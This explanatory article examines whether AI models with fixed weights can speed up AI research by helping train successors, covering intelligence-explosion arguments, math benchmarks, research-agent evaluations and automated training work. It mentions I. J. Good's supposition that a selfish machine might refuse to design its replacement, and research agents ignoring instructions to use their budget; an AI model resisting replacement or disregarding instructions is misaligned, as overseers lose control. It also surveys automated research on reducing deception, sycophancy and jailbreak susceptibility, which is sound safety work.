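# Can AI Research Accelerate Itself Through Successive Models That Do Not Learn on the Job?

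## How can AI models speed up AI research if they stop learning once trained?

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly stop learning once a company has finished training them. Their internal settings stay fixed after release, however much people use them. AI companies use these models to help build the next ones, for instance to write code or generate training data. An old idea in the theory of AI holds that better AI could help produce still better AI, faster and faster.

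Because its settings are fixed, a model that has run a thousand experiments goes into the next one with the abilities it had at the start, while a human researcher improves from project to project. Some people conclude that such a model cannot drive a runaway acceleration of AI research, an argument known as the frozen-skill objection. The usual reply is that a model that does not learn on the job can still work on training methods, and the gains then show up in the model that replaces it.

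### Training, and why it ends before use

These settings are called weights. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit's activity affects another's. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, describes how the weights start out random and training adjusts them bit by bit until the network responds usefully to its input. Everything a model can do without outside help comes from these weights.

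Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, a language model predicts a very large body of text word by word, and its errors determine how its weights change. It learns grammar, a good deal about the world and some ability to reason. Pretraining the most powerful systems occupies large data centres for several months, according to *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), an analysis published by the research organisation Forethought. Post-training comes next and is usually shorter. Much of it is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries a task many times, a person or a program scores the results, and the weights change so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In March 2025, Eth and Davidson already saw signs that post-training was growing longer and contributing more to what models can do.

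Each further training run produces new weights, which count here as a new model generation, whether the developers started from scratch or from an earlier model. This broad definition matters because training an existing model further can cost far less than training one from scratch.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, which makes it a frozen model. One reason is that new training tends to overwrite a neural network's old abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting that researchers first saw in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. Another reason is the risk of manipulation. Transformer points out that if every conversation changed the weights, hostile users could easily teach a model to be racist.

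Learning during use also makes testing harder. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on updating released models, treats this as the main burden, rather than computing time. A released model gathers a benchmark report, a review by people who tried to make it misbehave, and sometimes an outside sign-off, all of which apply to one exact set of weights. If the weights change, these documents no longer describe the model in use. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists similar burdens: training infrastructure, forgetting, and a new round of evaluation and safety checks for every update. Both papers propose a way around the problem, which is an incentive to make it look serious, but the burdens are real. Still, a developer who accepted them, or found an easy way to avoid them, could let a working model go on learning.

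### Where a system can get better

Even with fixed weights, a model can adapt within a session. If it is given a few worked examples, or the error message from its last attempt, it can use them in its next answer. This is called in-context learning, and OpenAI first demonstrated it convincingly with GPT-3 in 2020. It is limited by the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In early 2026, Transformer put the largest windows at one to two million tokens (words or pieces of words), and two million tokens is about 25 novels. The adaptation is lost when the session ends unless it has been written down.

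Models that do not learn after training can still improve at a task by using written rules from earlier attempts. Tablan and colleagues ran AI agents as customer-service staff at a simulated bank, with four attempts at each of 97 tasks and some 700 policy documents to search. After an attempt, the agent could save a short rule in a store that later attempts could search. When its only feedback was whether it had passed or failed, the model Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as it did without the store. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often. Models also benefited from each other's rules. Mistral Large gained about 22 percentage points over its own result without the store when it used rules saved by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and Sonnet gained about 7 points from Mistral's.

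Tablan and his colleagues work for the company that makes this memory system. Their agents repeatedly faced the same tasks, and in the stronger condition the right answer was already stored. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a frozen system can accumulate information and pass it to a different model, but much weaker evidence that such a system becomes more skilled.

Continual learning would go deeper, with a model making lasting improvements from experience during use, as a human employee does over a first year in a job. The most discussed way to get it is online training, in which developers update the weights continuously or at very short intervals, partly on data from the model's own recent work. Researchers have built small demonstrations. The Google demonstration that drew the most attention in late 2025 had at most 1.3 billion parameters (roughly, weights), compared with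 an estimated trillion in the company's flagship model at the time.

If models stop learning once trained, improvement has to come between generations. A company gathers better data or finds a better method, trains a new model, and puts it to work. This year's model is better than last year's, even though neither learned anything on the job. This already happens, with human researchers supplying most of the ideas. The dispute is about what will happen when models supply more of them.

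### The loop

Stated as a cycle, the reply to the frozen-skill objection goes like this:

1. Model *n*, whose weights are fixed, finds a better way to train models.
2. Its developers use that method to train model *n*+1.
3. Model *n*+1 is a better AI researcher than model *n*, and takes over the search for improvements.

The time from finding an improvement to having a model trained with it at work on the next improvement is the retraining cycle.

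Let *P*ₙ be the amount of research that all running copies of model *n* together get done in a month, and suppose this amount stays constant while the model is in service because the model does not learn on the job. Over a cycle of *T* months, the model produces *P*ₙ × *T* units of research, some of which lead to a better training method. Research speeds up if *P*ₙ₊₁ is larger than *P*ₙ. For example, if each model does 1.5 times as much research per month as the one before, starting from 100 units, monthly output runs 100, 150, 225, and about 338. Output is flat while each model is in service but climbs steeply over several generations, even though no model improves while at work. If *P*ₙ₊₁ is no larger than *P*ₙ, research does not speed up, but the lack of continual learning is not the reason. Good ideas may have become too hard to find, and whether the ratio of 1.5 would last as they get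 harder to find is a separate question.

A discovery about training can make the next model more productive by raising effective training compute, which is the computation developers spend on a training run multiplied by how efficiently their method uses it. If model *n* finds a way to filter the training text that gives the same performance with half the computation, a run of the old size has twice the effective training compute. Developers can use that gain to train a model of the same ability that takes less computation to run, and so run more copies on the same chips, or to train a more capable model. Either choice can raise *P*, though Eth and Davidson note that developers usually prefer greater capability. They describe OpenAI's step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo as mostly a gain in running efficiency and the step to GPT-4 as a gain in capability.

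A frozen model differs from a single employee who never improves, partly because many copies of it can run at once. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the computing power needed to train a leading model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. But they caution that the first systems able to do all of AI research might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand experts.

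The staircase also leaves out improvements that need no new weights, such as better instructions or better scaffolding (the surrounding program that lets a model use tools or divides a job among several copies). These improvements favour the loop because they raise the output of model *n* itself within days or weeks, so the steps need not be quite flat.

### Where the idea comes from

The statistician I. J. Good described the basic idea twice in the 1960s. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a gifted baby, educating it, teaching it how it was made, and asking it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He expected an explosive development in science to follow, and guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also saw a second route. He remarked that a selfish machine might not want to design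 its own replacement, and that people could get round this by letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

The better-known version came in Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which later writers often date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosopher's analysis of the argument, describes a sequence in which each machine designs a successor more intelligent than any machine its own designer could have made. The argument requires every machine in the series to be able to design a better one, but none of them has to change. The frozen-skill objection is strongest against a different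 picture, which the popular phrase "self-improvement" suggests, of a single machine rebuilding its own mind.

Chalmers separates this argument from another one, which he traces to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. If AI designs the chips it runs on, each doubling of chip speed also doubles the speed of the designers. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that takes six months. This version depends on factories to make the faster chips, and doubters have pressed that point ever since.

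Eth and Davidson asked whether progress in AI software could keep speeding up if AI systems could do every task in AI research but the stock of chips stayed the same. They use "software" to mean nearly everything apart from the hardware, including the structure of the network, the training algorithm, the data and the scaffolding. Accelerating AI progress caused by AI improving this software, with the stock of chips held fixed, would be a software-only intelligence explosion. They judged it reasonably likely under those conditions but said that nobody could be confident either way. The philosopher Thorstad is more sceptical of the older argument for an intelligence explosion, and contends in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the whole family of claims rests on growth assumptions that lack adequate support, and that Chalmers's defence does not fix this.

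By 2025 people in the industry were describing models that help build their successors as a practical matter. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck, at the launch of GPT-5, spoke of an older model helping to generate the training data for the next one. Eth and Davidson listed the months needed to train each new system among the main obstacles to an intelligence explosion, but thought that training time would more probably delay one than prevent it.

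### A laboratory that replaces its staff

A research group can get stronger even if its members never become more skilled after they join. Suppose the members can read, take notes and keep track of an experiment, but every quarter they are all replaced by new staff who have been through a better training course, which the departing members helped design. The new staff inherit the code and the papers. If the course does improve each time, the group will be much stronger in its eighth quarter than in its first.

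Whether AI research can work like this group depends on three things. The first is whether a frozen model can do research at all, given how much of a human scientist's skill seems to come from practice. The second is how long a cycle lasts, since training and deploying a new model may take much more or less than a quarter. The third is what knowledge is lost between generations because the people who had it never wrote it down.

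## Why might a model that cannot learn on the job be unable to do AI research?

Critics give quite different reasons for seeing fixed weights as a barrier to runaway acceleration, and training a new model addresses some of these objections much better than others.

The strongest claim is that a model that cannot learn on the job cannot find better training methods at all, because research requires adapting quickly to things nobody has seen before. If that is right, the process in which each model helps build a better successor never starts. A weaker claim is that such a model might find many useful things but will not work out how to make AI learn from experience as people do. The weakest claim is that these models can do useful research but learn nothing from doing it.

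### Research as a moving target

In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (November 2025, first titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence"), Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats general intelligence as the ability to learn quickly from little data. By this definition, a large stock of skills that took enormous amounts of data to acquire does not qualify.

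The main example is AlphaStar, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated many human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years and reached Grandmaster level, the game's top league. Bouchard compares this with a deliberately high estimate of human practice, in which a professional plays 16 hours a day from birth and reaches the same level at age 35. That is about 23 years of play, so even on this estimate the human learned more than 2,500 times faster.

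Some top players have guessed that AlphaStar's win rate levelled off because the league is small, so the same people met it repeatedly and learned how to beat it. Bouchard admits that this is anecdotal, but the general point is sound. A frozen program may win a five-game match in one sitting, but a hundred-game match over a month favours the human. Bouchard calls research "one of the most fluid, changing, unfrozen occupations" and concludes that a system that needs huge amounts of data to adapt cannot do it as a human does.

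In the comments under the essay, Bouchard explained that this form of the argument applies even to AI systems that can learn continually from new experience. It holds that they would still learn too slowly and generalise too poorly to be competent. On this view, more computing power would not solve the problem either. Bouchard cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up the reinforcement learning of language models by as much again as companies already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

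The ratio of 2,500 is less damaging than it looks, because it compares amounts of play rather than elapsed time. Many copies of AlphaStar played at once, so its 60,000 years of play took far less time, and when training ended every copy had the skill. A company that can generate experience cheaply can tolerate a very high ratio. AlphaStar also knew nothing except StarCraft, whereas a language model has already read much of what a researcher would read and can pick up the particulars of a new problem from its context. The ratio matters more where experience is slow and expensive to get. This is partly true of AI research, where an experiment may tie up many chips for days and return one ambiguous number. The comparison is therefore a reason to worry about whether a frozen model can do AI research, but it doesn't settle the question.

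### New results from fixed weights

Bouchard also claimed that, after trillions of words of output, no language model had come up with a single idea in any academic field that was both correct and new. Some evidence at the time supported this. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found solutions that were already in print. SiliconANGLE (2026) mentioned the episode again when OpenAI announced new results the following August.

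The claim has not held up since. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones that he found most interesting and that seemed hardest. Each had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved it. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time, no network access and no human guidance. It had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

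A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, settled none. One of Astra's results concerns networks of linked points. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that colouring a network so that linked points have different colours might take infinitely many colours, even if every finite piece came very close to needing only two. Astra proved that if the pieces come close enough, three colours always suffice. The proof took 15 hours and cost $218.

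Astra's weights stayed fixed throughout, but the surrounding program gave it a persistent memory, a to-do list and a way to hand subtasks to other copies, so the result is for a frozen model with scaffolding. No proof of any of the 68 existed when its training ended, so it cannot have recited one. It is harder to judge whether the proofs contain new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solutions to open problems often combine known techniques, and that experts may need time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one. A standard that excluded all recombination would also exclude much good human mathematics. Bouchard doubted that even a million times more data and computing would bring language models to a first correct and novel idea, but less than a year later that doubt looked wrong.

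Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five of the 68, including a problem that Erdős first posed in 1931. Its ability is still patchy. The five solutions took over $220,000 of computing across all attempts, and 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems produced nothing. The need to write everything in Lean probably lowers the scores. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, the research institute behind the benchmark, describes an extreme case. An 18-page proof by an OpenAI model became 1.2 million lines of Lean code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could simply cite. Epoch AI also keeps a running list of solutions by humans or machines, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which had reached 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them from a single release by OpenAI.

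That release, on 6 October, consisted of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. It is impressive, but the two in 68 is better evidence of what a frozen model can do, because OpenAI has not published the problems its model failed to solve, which by its own account number in the thousands. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes a mathematician at MIT who thinks it should. The mathematician Terence Tao has complained more generally that people announce AI's successes and leave out its failures. Some of the published results are also uncertain. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported, and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Only about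 42% of the main results have Lean proofs.

Even a Lean proof needs some human checking. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the accompanying paper (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, 2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but by a different argument from the paper's.

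### Somebody else's question

The Erdős results show that frozen models can produce something new. They are much weaker evidence about research in the wider sense, because Erdős and others had already asked the questions. Adamczewski and Bloom say that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that working out what the key steps should state is often much harder than proving them. A few mathematicians told *Scientific American* that OpenAI's October papers answer questions so specific, or so contrary to expert opinion, that the model may have posed them itself. OpenAI did not reply to the magazine on this point, so it is unconfirmed.

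Mathematics in Lean also has a checker that can establish for certain whether the model has succeeded, which most research lacks. Some problems in AI research can be checked automatically too. For example, a program can score every attempt to speed up the training of a small language model, and agents (models that take actions with software tools) have beaten human baselines at this task. But a person who chooses a research direction, or decides what evidence would settle a question, has no such score.

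Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this harder part in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They found two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but that were not yet public. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed what the agent had written as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues called this a shadow evaluation, since the agent works on the same question as the original study without seeing its findings.

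The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of two and one out of six. The agents proposed directions close to the original authors', then dismissed them based on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. Both agents had abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

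This looks a lot like what Bouchard would predict. The agents had the right criticism in front of them and did not change course, where a competent doctoral student would probably have redesigned the experiment. But it is less clear that fixed weights were the cause. Both agents finished with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could see their spending and had instructions to use the rest. Noticing this does not require learning on the job. The agents showed poor judgment, and a later model with equally fixed weights could have better judgment if its developers train for it.

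Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and had already answered the question their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in that company's own scaffolding and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model or scaffolding is unlikely to explain them. But Sol is also one of the models that solved none of the Erdős problems, and they did not test Astra. The evidence fits reasonably well with the claim that the frozen models available in mid-2026 cannot do open-ended research, but it falls well short of showing that fixed weights make such research impossible.

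### Can a poor learner discover how to learn?

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, notes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies were paying for large numbers of practice environments. In these environments, reinforcement learning teaches models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that this is a waste if models will soon learn on the job, since people do not need to rehearse every program they may one day use. If they will not soon do so, he argues, then AI that can do most human jobs is not close.

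Some people who expect fast progress say the environments are a clumsy way to build a superhuman AI researcher, but that a million copies of that researcher can then work out how to make AI learn properly. Patel compares this to the old joke about a business that loses money on every sale but makes it up in volume. He finds it very implausible that a system without the basic learning abilities of a child would solve a problem people have worked on for the better part of a century.

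Patel also argues that AI companies must expect their models to keep learning poorly on the job, because the companies train them in skills that an automated AI researcher would not need, such as making a consultant's PowerPoint slides. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a company that expected to automate research in three years would still want to sell something to consultants in the meantime.

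Patel's laboratory example is better. A biologist told him that her work had recently involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner said that this was a textbook problem and that one could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this misses the point, because nobody will build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides and then another for the next small task. Human workers are valuable because they need no such pipeline. Research requires many judgments like the biologist's, and a researcher who could not learn to make them would struggle.

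A million copies of a researcher may contribute a lot to a problem if each contributes a little, though they are no help if each contributes nothing. Repeated attempts have already helped in mathematics. Astra found two of its five Erdős solutions in only one of three attempts each. The failures cost money but misled no one, because the checker rejects bad proofs. Whether repeated attempts would help in the search for better learning methods depends on how easily researchers can recognise one. There is some hope, since they can at least measure whether a model gets better at a task with practice.

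Researchers can also build systems with abilities they lack themselves. The programmers whose Go program beat a world champion could not have beaten him. Patel's argument therefore works only if *doing the research* requires learning on the job, and he supports that claim on the same ground as Bouchard, for which the evidence is mixed.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had disputed this earlier in 2025, in reply to a previous essay in which Patel called continual learning a huge bottleneck. Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay and gave a similar rough date, around 2032, for when AI progress would become extreme. But he thought that current systems fall short of human learners in degree rather than in kind. He described people as learning at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. In his view, AI systems judge their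 own results less reliably than people do and learn less from each piece of experience (lower sample efficiency).

Greenblatt expected companies to get around low sample efficiency by building many practice environments, spending heavily on computing where feedback is scarce, and training a skill once for use by every copy. So he thought AI would probably automate AI research fully before it matched the best humans at learning on the job.

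The order he gave the two milestones follows from a rough calculation. He guessed that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ operations soon, more than 3,000 times as many. A system that learned as efficiently as a person, using a similar amount of computing, could therefore take in thousands of lifetimes of learning in one training run and would be vastly superhuman almost at once. Human-level sample efficiency is thus an extremely high bar, and a system well short of it might be able to automate research.

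This is a good reply to the idea that AI must learn like a child before it can do anything important, but it is still a forecast. Greenblatt said that reinforcement learning was improving on both weaknesses but did not quantify how fast. His methods work best when someone can build a practice environment and score the results. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied did well on that kind of work and badly on the rest.

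Daniel Kokotajlo, a lead author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, answered the same essay in a comment on Patel's site. He thought their only serious disagreement was over when AI would learn on the job, which Patel gave even odds of happening by 2032 and Kokotajlo by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo expected AI systems to become superhuman programmers in early 2028. They would speed up algorithmic progress and then automate all of AI research, which would speed up progress again. Innovations that seem likely to come in 2032, such as flexible online learning, would then arrive later in 2028.

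For that to work, AI systems must get through about four years of ordinary progress in less than one, so research has to run at least four times as fast on average. Whether better programming can do that depends on how much of research time is spent programming. If instant programming removes a share *s* of a project's time and leaves the rest unchanged, research goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. Removing half of the time doubles the speed, and a fourfold gain requires removing three quarters. Some of the remaining work is choosing questions and responding to bad results, which the agents in the shadow evaluation failed to do well.

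Kokotajlo's compressed timetable depends partly on full automation of research. In his sequence, AI systems automate research before they can learn flexibly on the job, and then discover how to learn that way. This assumes that systems without that ability can do this kind of research, which Patel doubts. The timetable will seem reasonable to anyone who already thinks they can, but it gives doubters no new reason to agree.

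Bouchard assumed the opposite in the comments on the essay, arguing that AI able to do AI research would need advances so fundamental that general intelligence would arrive anyway, so automated research cannot bring it forward. That holds only if AI can do either all of the research or none of it. If frozen models can take over a third of the work, for example, then by the same formula they make research 50% faster overall, which brings forward the arrival of general intelligence without the models themselves being generally intelligent.

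### Experience that leaves no trace

Even if a frozen model can do useful research, it does not get better at the job through experience. Patel observes that people become more capable mostly through experience in the relevant field, and he expects this kind of learning, spread across the whole economy, to drive AI progress once AI reaches human level. Stored notes and long contexts only partly replace this learning.

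In this version of the objection, the model's work is useful but the model does not learn from it. Retraining answers this directly, because developers can use the work to train the next model. AlphaStar could not adjust to the players who had found its weaknesses, but DeepMind could in principle have trained a successor on the games AlphaStar lost. The loop speeds up research as long as each model gets more done than the last, even if none of them improves while deployed.

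Mathematical ability can rise steeply between generations of models that do not learn on the job. Under identical conditions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the 68 Erdős problems, while Astra solved two. Each model had one attempt per problem, so a gap of two could be luck, but Astra solved the colouring problem in all six of Epoch's attempts, which makes luck a poor explanation for that result. The comparison does not separate the contribution of earlier models from that of human researchers, so it does not show that the models caused the improvement.

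A model that cannot learn on the job falls further behind one that can as the retraining cycle gets longer. Suppose, for illustration, that a learner gains 5% of its starting output each month, while a frozen model that starts level with it does not improve. The learner would get about 12% more done over six months, which a developer might barely notice, but about 57% more over two years. The frozen model's developers can make up the difference only by including what it found in the next model's training.

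## How do one model's improvements to training get into its successor?

A frozen model can pass on its experience only indirectly, through files such as a faster program, a list of training settings, a few thousand example answers, or a note on how to run an experiment properly. Some of these files change the next model's weights, while others help any model that uses them. How long a discovery takes to have an effect depends largely on the kind of file that holds it.

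| What the model improves | What it leaves behind | What uses it | How soon it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Faster programs in the developer's code library | Pretraining and post-training | Once engineers install it, sometimes partway through a run |
| Training recipe | Settings and network designs, with a record of what worked | Usually the next pretraining run, from its first day | When that run ends, often months later |
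| Training data | Filtered text, example answers, practice tasks and programs that grade them | Pretraining for text, post-training for the rest | Months for pretraining, perhaps days or weeks for post-training |
| Tools and instructions | Scaffolding code, prompts and notes | The running model, with no training | Hours or days |

### Faster code for the same training

Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying very large grids of numbers, which small programs called kernels do on the chips. Kernels that do the same arithmetic can run at quite different speeds, depending on how they divide the work into pieces that fit the chip's memory. A faster kernel should produce the same model in less time. Writing faster kernels is one of the easier jobs to hand over to an AI system, because engineers can check a new kernel against the old one.

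Google has used its Gemini models to speed up Gemini's training through a system called AlphaEvolve. The models write many versions of a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's own paper, reports that the system found a better way to divide up one matrix multiplication in Gemini's training, which made that operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This is a small working example of the loop, in which frozen models shorten the training of models like themselves.

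The saving was small because the kernel was a small part of the job. A program that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so a total saving of 1% means the kernel took up only about a twentieth of Gemini's training time. Even a kernel that took no time would have saved only about 5%. The same limit, known as Amdahl's law, applies to how much research would speed up if programming became instant. The saving in labour was larger, because AlphaEvolve replaced weeks of work by experts with days of automated experiments.

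A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure. In two days it had found new rules for managing a cache (a small, fast store of data), a job that had previously taken people months. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's code probably had more room for improvement than Google's, which specialists had already tuned heavily. The update gives no newer figure for Gemini's own training. AlphaEvolve also helps design Google's next AI chips, but those gains arrive only after the chips are manufactured, and by definition they are not part of a software-only intelligence explosion.

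Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports results from the same test run on each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it, and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52-fold. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

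Anthropic warns against reading this as a real-world gain in training speed. The result depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and the code behind a company's largest runs presumably contains far less than the code in a test exercise. The comparison between models is more informative, since the task stayed the same. In eleven months, models that never learned on the job went from slightly below the human's result to far beyond it. The skill may also speed up research more broadly, because much AI research consists of small training runs, and making those faster lets a laboratory run more of them on the same chips.

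Large training runs also break, and AI models now help to keep them going. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the coding model as the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself". Researchers used early versions of the model to monitor and debug the training that led to later versions. Codex tracked patterns throughout the run, proposed fixes, and built applications that let people see how the model's behaviour differed from that of earlier models. An earlier set of weights can therefore help train a later one within what customers see as a single release.

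OpenAI does not say how many days or chips this saved. The 25% speed-up it mentions is in how fast the finished model runs for users. A case from Anthropic gives some idea of how much time such help can save. A routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. By testing one setting at a time, Claude found the debugging option responsible in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days. Such repairs mainly help the run in progress and do little for later models.

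### Recipes from small models

A training recipe is the set of choices that determine how much a model learns from a given amount of computing, such as the layout of the network, the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes of weights) and the learning rate (how large each change is). Engineers have to test a new recipe by training a model with it and measuring how good that model is, because a better recipe produces a different model, whose output can't simply be checked against the old one's. This can take months at full size, so AI systems mostly search for recipes on small models.

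Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, set up such a search in March 2026. He let an AI coding agent edit one file of training code. After each change, the agent trained a small language model for up to five minutes, measured how well the model predicted text outside its training data, and kept the change if the score improved. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, and its training time fell by 11%. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports a drop from 2.02 hours to 1.80 for a model that matches the quality of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

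Karpathy thought he had already tuned this code well by hand, and was surprised at how much the agent found. The changes were ordinary ones that a patient engineer could have made. For example, in another run, whose record Garry's List reproduces, the agent kept 15 of 83 changes. It halved the batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update to its weights), raised some learning rates, and shortened the stretch of earlier text that parts of the network use. Karpathy chose the score and wrote the agent's instructions. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that many observers see a large gap between agents that respond to engineers' requests and agents that manage the whole effort.

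Fewer than 3% of the 700 experiments produced an improvement. That rate is excellent when a failed experiment takes five minutes but useless when it takes weeks on a large cluster, so the value of this kind of search depends on whether improvements found on small models also work on large ones.

The most careful test of this concerns safety rather than efficiency. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in open models of about two to seven billion parameters. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, train the model with it for about 30 minutes on one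 chip, receive a score on several benchmarks, and post the result on a forum where the others could build on it. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method counted only if the model kept its abilities in tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

Each method was a complete training program that anyone could rerun. One method for reducing deception puts a wrong fact in a passage, such as the wrong capital for a country, and trains the model to correct it. A paired example contains the right fact and trains the model to confirm it. The two examples differ only in whether the fact is true, so the model has to learn to respond to truth and can't succeed by contradicting whatever it reads.

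For all ten problems, the agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains held when the researchers applied the methods to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers worked on seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each idea, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem and saw a score each time, while the humans could not revise their ideas after submitting them. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

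The agents mostly used ideas people had already had. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one published approach. But a training method need not be original to make the next model better.

The largest model in those transfer tests had 14 billion parameters, a small fraction of the size of a leading commercial model. In another experiment, agents worked directly on a 72-billion-parameter model for a week and reduced all ten problems together, so the approach can still work on a model about five times as large.

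An earlier project gives more reason for caution. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on how to train a strong model when its only supervisor is a weaker one, a problem that matters for any loop in which each model is meant to help train a more capable successor. Anthropic reports that two human researchers, working for about a week, recovered roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so a method that works nearly perfectly on the models agents test on can still disappoint on the model the developer wants to build.

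### Data, practice tasks and graders

A frozen model can also change what its successor is trained on. It can select the useful part of a large body of text, write example answers, invent practice problems, and write the graders that score attempts at those problems during reinforcement learning. The selected text can't be used until the next pretraining run. The example answers, problems, and graders are used in post-training, so they can take effect much sooner.

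Chen and colleagues tried this route on a commercial model. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 (a version saved partway through its training) and asked it to reduce all ten problems at once. Sonnet could write training data but could not change the training method. It was slightly weaker than the model it was helping to train, scoring 156 on Epoch AI's index of general capability against 158 for Opus 4.8.

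Sonnet tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples, which Sonnet built from simple templates and public datasets. This solution closed 65% of the safety gap as measured by Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in scenarios meant to provoke bad behaviour. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. Published training pipelines for open models use more than a hundred times as much data for this stage, but they target many more than ten problems.

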